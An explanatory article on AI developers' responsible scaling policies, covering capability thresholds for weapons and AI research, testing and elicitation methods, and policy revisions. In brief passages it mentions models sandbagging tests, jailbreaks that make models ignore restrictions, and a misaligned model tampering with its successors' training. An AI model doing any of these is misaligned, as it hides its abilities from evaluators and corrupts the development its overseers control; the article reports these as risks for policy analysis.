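# Responsible scaling policies: what they say about capability thresholds and what they leave out about research priorities

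## What a responsible scaling policy is

A responsible scaling policy is a public document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities would make its models dangerous and which protections it will have in place once a model has them. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a typical promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May 2025 to February 2026. If a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, Anthropic would release it only with defences that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse and strong security against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

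People who work on AI policy call a promise of this form an if-then commitment. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argued that developers can adopt such commitments without first agreeing on whether major AI risks are close, a question that divides the field. They need to agree only that certain measures would be called for if certain situations arose.

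### The parts of a commitment

Anthropic's weapons commitment has five parts, and most others come apart in much the same way.

The threat is the harm the developer wants to prevent, together with a believable path to it. In this example, a person who lacks the skill to build such a weapon gets the missing expertise from a model. The main policies address very large-scale harm. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set the minimum at roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in force, gives no figure and refers to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

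The capability threshold is the level of ability at which that path opens, in this case the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. The developer then has to test whether a model has reached it. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, staff had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless they could show that it fell well short.

The safeguard is whatever reduces the risk to an acceptable level. For this threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), extra checks on trusted users exempt from the classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security controls.

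The last part of a policy is the rule for what the developer does if a safeguard is not ready. Policies differ most on this rule, so two that name the same danger and the same defence can still bind their developers to quite different degrees. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives a strict version. Under this version, a developer that cannot stop its model from helping with bioweapons should not deploy it, even to its own staff. A developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the model as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. Anthropic's 2025 wording was looser, promising to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. Anthropic's 2026 version keeps almost the same threshold for chemical and biological weapons and promises to maintain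 or improve existing protections, but it attaches no rule for stopping to that threshold.

Nearly all of these commitments use a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters or monitoring. For this reason, Anthropic in 2023 treated the risk of using a model separately from the risk of merely possessing one. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. The "scaling" in the name of these policies means any large increase in what models can do, whether from more compute or better algorithms.

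AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the work of designing, training and testing new models. The policies list it as a dangerous capability in its own right, alongside helping to make bioweapons. Anthropic explains in its 2026 policy that a model able to do this work could speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats arrive very quickly.

### Where the policies came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the general idea of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 and credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design. METR described such a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. It hoped for support both from people who feared AI and wanted a moratorium, since development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared, and from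 people who thought the fear premature, since development would continue until then. The approach depended on tests accurate enough to show whether dangerous abilities had appeared, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new.

METR also wanted accountability, which no single if-then commitment can provide. This meant giving outsiders ways to check that a developer keeps its word and guarding against rushed or hidden changes to the policy. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and presented the policies as a first step that companies could take before regulation.

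Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its own account. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). The companies use different terms for their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and during development as well for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause a given severe harm.

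On September 1, 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet that threshold. Given suitable tools and access, it could find unreported security holes and develop attacks on them, even against a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing each step. OpenAI was already revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

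Twelve companies have a policy of this general kind, according to the latest count, in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (March 2026). That matches METR's list from December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had yet to publish one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

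Twelve is also a generous count, because only nine of the policies contained capability thresholds when METR compared them. Without a threshold, a policy has no capability condition to trigger its commitments. Nine policies gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. METR counted Anthropic among those eight based on its 2025 policy, but Anthropic has since made its firmest promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

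California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, now requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework that covers, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Ziosi et al. (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have taken up similar approaches. Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

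### AI Safety Levels and the versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic organised version 1.0 of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of precautions that included all those of the levels below.

ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models that were current at the time, including Claude 2. These might give a user some weapons-related information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to act and copy themselves without human help. For ASL-3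 models, Anthropic promised security that would probably stop non-state thieves and make theft expensive even for governments. It also promised not to release any such model until experts had tried thoroughly to elicit catastrophic behaviour and failed.

Anthropic left ASL-4 and above undefined. Unlike biosafety levels, which describe germs that already exist, the higher ASLs referred to systems that nobody had built, and the company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". It committed to defining the tests for each new level before training models at the level below, and to pausing scaling or delaying releases whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

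The levels have become less important since then. In version 2.0, the term ASL stopped referring to models and referred only to sets of safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used it to describe the protections it already has, because it concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. The company has revised the policy eight times and still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2, 2026.

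| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy, with AI Safety Levels and a commitment to pause if protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; adds a threshold for AI R&D |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI R&D threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
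| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite: drops the pause commitment, separates Anthropic's own plans from advice to the whole industry, and introduces Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI R&D threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body alongside the board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
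| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI R&D threshold again; narrows the group of staff who must receive unredacted Risk Reports |

Five of the eight revisions (2.0, 2.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4) changed the threshold for AI R&D. Anthropic has struggled with this threshold more than any other, and admits in the notes to version 3.4 that it has been hard to define precisely.

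### Permitted action and directed research

A responsible scaling policy can cover what a developer may do with a model, such as train it further, use it in-house or sell access to it. It can also cover what the developer should find out, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere, or how long a filter would last against attackers who keep learning. Whether an action is permitted can be answered with a yes, a no, or a yes with certain safeguards. Guidance on research looks more like a work plan that puts problems in order and gives each a share of staff, compute and AI labour.

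Developers wrote their policies mainly to settle what they are allowed to do. The best evidence is the list of nine elements METR found the policies share: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting a release, conditions for halting development, thorough testing, a timetable for tests, accountability, and a procedure for updates. Even the testing is there to establish which rule applies to a given model. None of the nine elements covers the choice of safety research.

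The founders of the idea expected the policies to influence research indirectly. METR argued in 2023 that a policy would show a developer which protective measures to put first, and it counted alignment research, the effort to make models reliably pursue what their developers intend, among those measures. A company that wants to go past a threshold must be able to meet the safeguards for it, so it works on whatever it lacks. This gives the company clear direction when the missing safeguard is well understood, such as tighter control over who can reach the weights, but much less when nobody knows what an adequate safeguard would be.

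Both founding documents acknowledge this difficulty. Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that the higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs, because developers generally had no way at the time to produce positive evidence that a model was safe. METR went further on AI that could automate AI research. It thought adequate protection against such a system might have to wait for major advances in the basic science of AI safety, which could take a long and unpredictable time. It suggested that developers pause indefinitely until enough progress had been made, but did not specify which advances to look for or who should look for them.

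The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the part of Anthropic's current policy that comes closest to directing research. It is a public list of safety goals, which the company intends to encourage work it would otherwise find hard to prioritise and fund.

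## How capability thresholds are defined and tested

What a responsible scaling policy permits or requires depends on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy defines such a threshold as a level of ability, specified in advance, at which the current safeguards would leave a meaningfully higher risk, so the developer needs to upgrade them.

A compute threshold is a limit on the processing power used to train a model. It is easy to check but a poor guide to what a model can do, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy used compute only to decide when to test. It required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more processing.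 A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute.

A benchmark score alone doesn't establish that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed one. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then considers those scores alongside the rest of the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

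A model's risk depends not only on its capabilities but also on its safeguards, who can use it and what people could already do without it, so a capability threshold is not a level of risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, separates the "inherent" risk of a model without safeguards from the "residual" risk that remains once they are in place. Thresholds concern the inherent risk, so a model can cross one and still be acceptable to release if its safeguards make the residual risk low enough.

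### The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a lower and a higher threshold for these weapons.

| Source | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one |
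| OpenAI, version 2 | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can itself, with suitable equipment, carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat |
| Google, version 3.1 | Tracked: the model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical: the model helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

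The columns only roughly correspond. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the lower threshold concerns helping beginners with known weapons, and the higher one concerns helping skilled teams with novel weapons. Google DeepMind's higher threshold covers the same attackers as its lower one but requires more harm. A model that helped specialists invent a new pathogen but gave beginners little help would cross the higher threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI, but might cross neither of Google DeepMind's.

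All three companies consider "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using the model, which has to be measured against a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is useful because each increase in uplift could look small, even as the total kept growing, if developers compared each new model only with the one before.

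Anthropic also explains its higher threshold. The weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and the specialists it would otherwise need might number only a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic gives no such details for the lower threshold, so what counts as "significantly help" is a matter of judgement.

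Whether a danger gets a threshold depends partly on whether anyone can test for it. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible path to harm and a way to measure progress along it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Anthropic's current thresholds also exclude nuclear and radiological weapons, although its 2025 version included them. Google DeepMind still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

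### From threat model to test result

Anthropic described its testing procedure more fully in the 2025 policy than in the present one. The procedure began with a threat model, which set out who might cause the harm, how they might do it, and what missing ability was stopping them. For example, a small group might be able to buy laboratory equipment but be unable to get the procedures to work. Staff had to make a convincing case that they had mapped the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, and that no route they had left untested carried a substantial risk.

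Developers test models on proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that call for some of the skills needed to build a weapon, because having people build one with the model would be too dangerous. OpenAI divides biological weapon development into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts write questions for each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. Other tests check whether the model can use tools directly, for example to order materials online. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model its framework covers. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve questioning by human experts, an outside evaluation, or a study in a working biology laboratory.

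Proxy tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model might answer written questions about a procedure well but be unable to guide a beginner through it, or it might fail a test because the test was badly designed. Anthropic therefore asked staff to explain the test results and to check that they reflected the model's ability.

A low score also means little if the testers did not try hard, so the next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic's staff had to assume that an attacker might steal the weights or find a "jailbreak", a way of getting the model to ignore its restrictions, so they tested models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. They also had to allow for whatever a realistic attacker could add, including further training, expert prompting and "scaffolding", software that lets a model use tools and work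 through a task in steps.

OpenAI similarly tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at their most capable settings. It treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance after its release. A model might also do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI responds by finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

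### Safety buffers and the 2024 self-review

Developers test models at intervals, so they use a safety buffer, a margin that guards against a model crossing a threshold between tests. The first version of Anthropic's policy required a new round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The tests were meant to be triggered while a model was still a sixfold increase below the threshold. If a model narrowly avoided triggering them, its effective compute could increase fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold.

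The sixfold buffer only works if staff can tell from a test result how far a model is from the threshold, and Anthropic's staff could not. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence anyway, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but warned that it might need proper predictions later.

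The review listed three other lapses. The most recent round of tests had finished three days after its three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the autonomy-testing tasks named in the policy without updating it, though an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one, or having the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the weak elicitation is more worrying because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

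Anthropic published the review together with version 2.0 of its policy, which relaxed two of the rules the company had failed to follow. It extended the testing interval to six months, explaining that teams had been testing often at the expense of testing well under the three-month schedule. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much further training would improve a model's results. The second change was reasonable, because a buffer that nobody can measure offers little protection, but informal estimates are much harder for outsiders to check.

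Google still has a buffer but doesn't publish a number for it. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets a developer under pressure explain away a warning.

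### Ruling a threshold in or out

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a developer's rule for such cases matters a great deal. Anthropic's 2025 rule was to presume that the model had crossed it. Anthropic staff set out the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the evidence ruled the threshold out. Before releasing the model, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also allowed for a long period in which the company applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule the threshold out, even though the model was not demonstrably close to it.

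In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but Claude's knowledge of the subject had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer do so. The company did rule out the need for ASL-4 protections. When in doubt, it makes sense to choose the stronger protections. They cost money and may block some legitimate questions, but adding them too late may help someone carry out an attack.

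Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no such default. The Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more research. If the automated scores stay below their indicative levels, the group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further.

In practice, though, OpenAI has also taken precautions before confirming that a threshold was met. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in Astra, which was still in development. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of test results. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging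 Face* (2026), much of the research involving Astra was still on hold, and so was OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After further tests, the company confirmed on September 1 that Astra had met the threshold, more than three weeks after it announced the precautions.

Anthropic's policy no longer requires it to treat a capability threshold as crossed when it is unsure, though it can still choose to do so. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether that assessment is adequate.

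### How far tests and real harm can differ

The lower weapons threshold concerns what a person with little training could do with a model's help. The most direct way to test this is to put such people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. The trial compared how well people completed a core set of biology tasks with and without help from AI models available in mid-2025, and found no significant difference.

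Those models date from around the time Anthropic decided it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower threshold. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic never claimed to have shown that the model crossed it. They suggest that a model's knowledge can worry its testers even when the model is of limited use to a beginner in a laboratory. Part of this gap arises because developers have experts draw out everything a model can do, while a novice may not know what to ask or may lack the manual skill to follow a correct answer.

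The trial is weaker evidence that models are safe. With only 153 participants, it could have missed a modest effect, which could matter if a very large number of people had access to the model. The tasks also covered only part of what a weapon requires, and someone with more training might get more out of the same help. Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025 but wasn't published until February 2026. Under its mid-2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. A laboratory trial on this scale can be used to check whether the quicker tests are any good, but its results come too late to inform the decision on whether to release a particular model.

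Sudden jumps in ability are also a problem for developers that test at intervals. A buffer gives warning if ability grows steadily, because a model passes through it before reaching the threshold. If a single training run carried a model across the whole buffer, the developer would get its first warning when the model was already over the threshold. Developers can test more often or earlier in training, and OpenAI did identify Astra's abilities before release. But the model already existed by then, and an attacker could have stolen its weights.

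### Whether the thresholds are too vague to bind

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" in threshold definitions require a lot of judgment from the people who apply them. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it unclear which capability OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry describes. When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected.

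A deeper objection is that the thresholds contain no probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to keep the estimated frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. People can dispute the estimate or whether the limit is strict enough, but they know what the limit is. Suppose that a model would significantly help one science graduate in ten to make a weapon and be useless to the other nine. The wording of Anthropic's lower threshold does not settle whether that model has crossed it, or how likely an attack would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. A developer could therefore decide such cases in its own favour without breaking its policy.

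Developers reply that more precise thresholds would only look rigorous. When Anthropic gave up fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they might miss new dangers or give warnings well below the level of real concern. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The sixfold buffer supports this argument, since it was an exact number that the company could not reliably measure. The comparison with nuclear power is also limited, because engineers understand how reactors fail and have decades of operating records, while there is almost no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

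This is a good reason not to fix test scores years ahead, but a much weaker reason to leave open what happens when the tests are inconclusive. In 2025, Anthropic had no fixed tests, but it had committed to treating an uncertain case as a crossing, and it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on that basis. A developer can make that commitment without a mature science of testing. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would ultimately like third parties to judge whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate. For now, the company that wants to release a model also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

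## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

A model that can help beginners make a biological weapon adds one danger, but one that speeds up AI research brings every other danger closer, because the developer using it reaches its remaining thresholds sooner. If a company expected to be two years away from a model that could design novel weapons, doubling the pace of progress would leave it only one year to prepare safeguards.

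Testing would also have to speed up. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that effective compute was growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would reach the fourfold increase that triggers a full assessment in just under five months. At twice that rate, it would take a little over two months, and the assessment itself could take about one month.

The weapons thresholds concern outsiders who use a model or steal it. The people who use a model to speed up AI research are mainly the developer's own staff, so the danger can begin before the model is released. Tom Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, 2025) describes the risks. A misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successors, or a company could gain enormous power from an AI workforce that it alone controls. Rivals might also become less careful for fear of falling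 behind. The need for chips currently restrains such a race, because companies have to wait for new chips or raise money to buy more, and they can roughly estimate how many their rivals own. Rapid progress from better software alone would remove both restraints.

### How Anthropic's definition changed

Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 because it feared that models might improve faster than it could assess them. It also thought that automated AI research might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. In version 3.4, Anthropic names energy, robotics and weapons development among those fields. For now it tests only for AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess.

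Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years of progress in one year, measured at the average rate for 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2-fold growth in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a threefold gain from improvements made after the main training. Two years at that rate is 1,225-fold (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Staff could rule out both levels with an easier test, by showing that a model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

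Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level. A model now crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This definition gave staff no way to separate a model's contribution from that of extra chips or people.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with a test that a developer meets if its models can replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause. The second condition matters because progress could speed up greatly while people still did part of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking that possibility.

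Version 3.4 keeps both routes but makes the second harder to meet. Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must be likely if the trend continues, whereas in version 3.1 it only had to be possible.

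Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems did enough research to keep it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1, but no faster than before, so it would not satisfy the one in version 3.4. Anthropic made this change deliberately because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the building of the next, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that.

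This makes sense for a threshold about speed. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the overall pace held steady and some people remained irreplaceable. Only Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings would then apply.

The second route applies if progress has doubled or if Anthropic expects it to double. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met because it expected a doubling. Days earlier, it had written that it might meet the threshold imminently.

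### What it takes to double progress

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much compute and improve its algorithms enough to get three times as much out of each unit. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", so two such years give an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Doubling the rate of progress means making that 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

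If compute still grows only threefold in that year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

Doubling researchers' output would not achieve this. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if they have twice as many ideas but no more chips, some ideas have to wait. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a simple formula for this effect in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

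pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Both inputs are multiples of their earlier levels. Labour measures how fast the staff work, so a value of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Compute is the processing power available for experiments. If compute stays the same, doubling labour makes algorithmic progress only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress requires about 3.5 times as much labour.

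Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, took 3.5 as the point at which Anthropic would reach its threshold. That figure is probably too low, because the formula covers only algorithmic progress and the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of overall progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. With those weights, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2), which takes about 5.3 times the labour. In Anthropic's own example, where algorithms and compute contribute equally, doubling overall progress would take about 7.4 times the labour.

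These figures depend heavily on the exponents, which are informed guesses. Greenblatt considers a labour exponent as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, doubling overall progress takes about 3.7 times the labour, and at 0.3 about 21 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and estimates four to nine times. She adds that a company needs still more labour to sustain the faster pace, because researchers use up the easiest discoveries sooner. Her rough estimate for Anthropic after several months of acceleration is ten times.

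Anthropic's estimate was much higher. When it introduced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it reported that staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold. It estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Greenblatt doubted this, if Anthropic meant the same thing by productivity as he did. By his formula, a 40-fold gain would make overall progress more than five times as fast. A company that expects to need a 40-fold gain will therefore think it is far from the threshold when, on Greenblatt's figures, it is close.

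The formula could also overstate the effect of extra labour, because it implies that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a model in which the two are harder to substitute for each other, as labour and capital are in American manufacturing. In that model, software progress could never become more than about six times as fast, however much labour AI supplied. Overall progress could still double under that limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration has already ruled out the strictest limits of this kind, although a shortage of compute might slow progress later.

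### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.0, also had two levels for machine-learning research.

| Source | Pace of progress | Work the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Overall AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
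| OpenAI, version 2, High | No criterion | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Works as a research scientist at a superhuman level |
| Google, version 3.0 | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates through use of the model | Fully automates the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

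OpenAI's High level is well below Anthropic's threshold. Giving every researcher an assistant is more like adding staff than making existing staff faster, and Greenblatt considers extra staff much less useful. Even if the assistants doubled labour as he defines it, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI's Critical level is far more demanding, since it requires progress at five times the 2024 pace. If progress at both companies tripled, Anthropic could have crossed its threshold while OpenAI was still well below the speed required for Critical.

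Google DeepMind gave no figure for a substantial acceleration, so its staff had more room for judgement. It also counted only acceleration that had already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast. Its cost condition was stricter too, so a model that could replace every researcher at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

### Davidson's proposal

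In March 2025, Davidson proposed his own threshold in what he called a rough research note. It is based on the pace of software progress, which includes better algorithms, training methods and tools but not growth in training compute. In his view, AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023 would be very dangerous. At that pace, if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would instead halve every four months and fall eightfold in a year. He expected that this speed-up would require AI to automate more than three-quarters of research tasks, and that further acceleration might follow soon after.

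Davidson's threshold is close to Anthropic's. In Anthropic's ninefold example, tripling the pace of software progress gives the 81-fold gain that counts as doubling the overall pace. The main difference is that Davidson wanted companies to act earlier, when AI had plausibly doubled the pace of software progress. In the same example, this would bring a 27-fold gain, or one and a half times the usual overall pace. A developer that saw this warning sign would have to pause development unless it already had a set of protective measures.

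Davidson proposes that companies measure software progress every two months and look for three years' worth within 18 months, so that they do not react to a lucky few months. One year's worth within six months would be enough if AI was very likely the cause. Neither measurement would give much warning of a sudden jump, so he added a second indicator based on what a model can do. For example, a company might give each new model ten research tasks and argue that a model that cannot complete five of them alone could not greatly speed up progress.

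The protective measures he considered most important were:

- security strong enough to stop both a well-resourced state and the company's own models;
- alignment work, restrictions and monitoring good enough to keep a misaligned model from corrupting AI development;
- an outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to advance capabilities quickly.

He gave lower priority to a limit on how fast a company may improve its models, a governance structure that can put the public interest before shareholders' interests, and better measurement of software progress. He also suggested that a company use at least twice as much compute to run models on alignment research as on improving capabilities. He was least sure about this measure because the ratio was arbitrary and the two kinds of work can be hard to separate. It is the only measure that governs how a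 company divides its research effort, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no such ratio.

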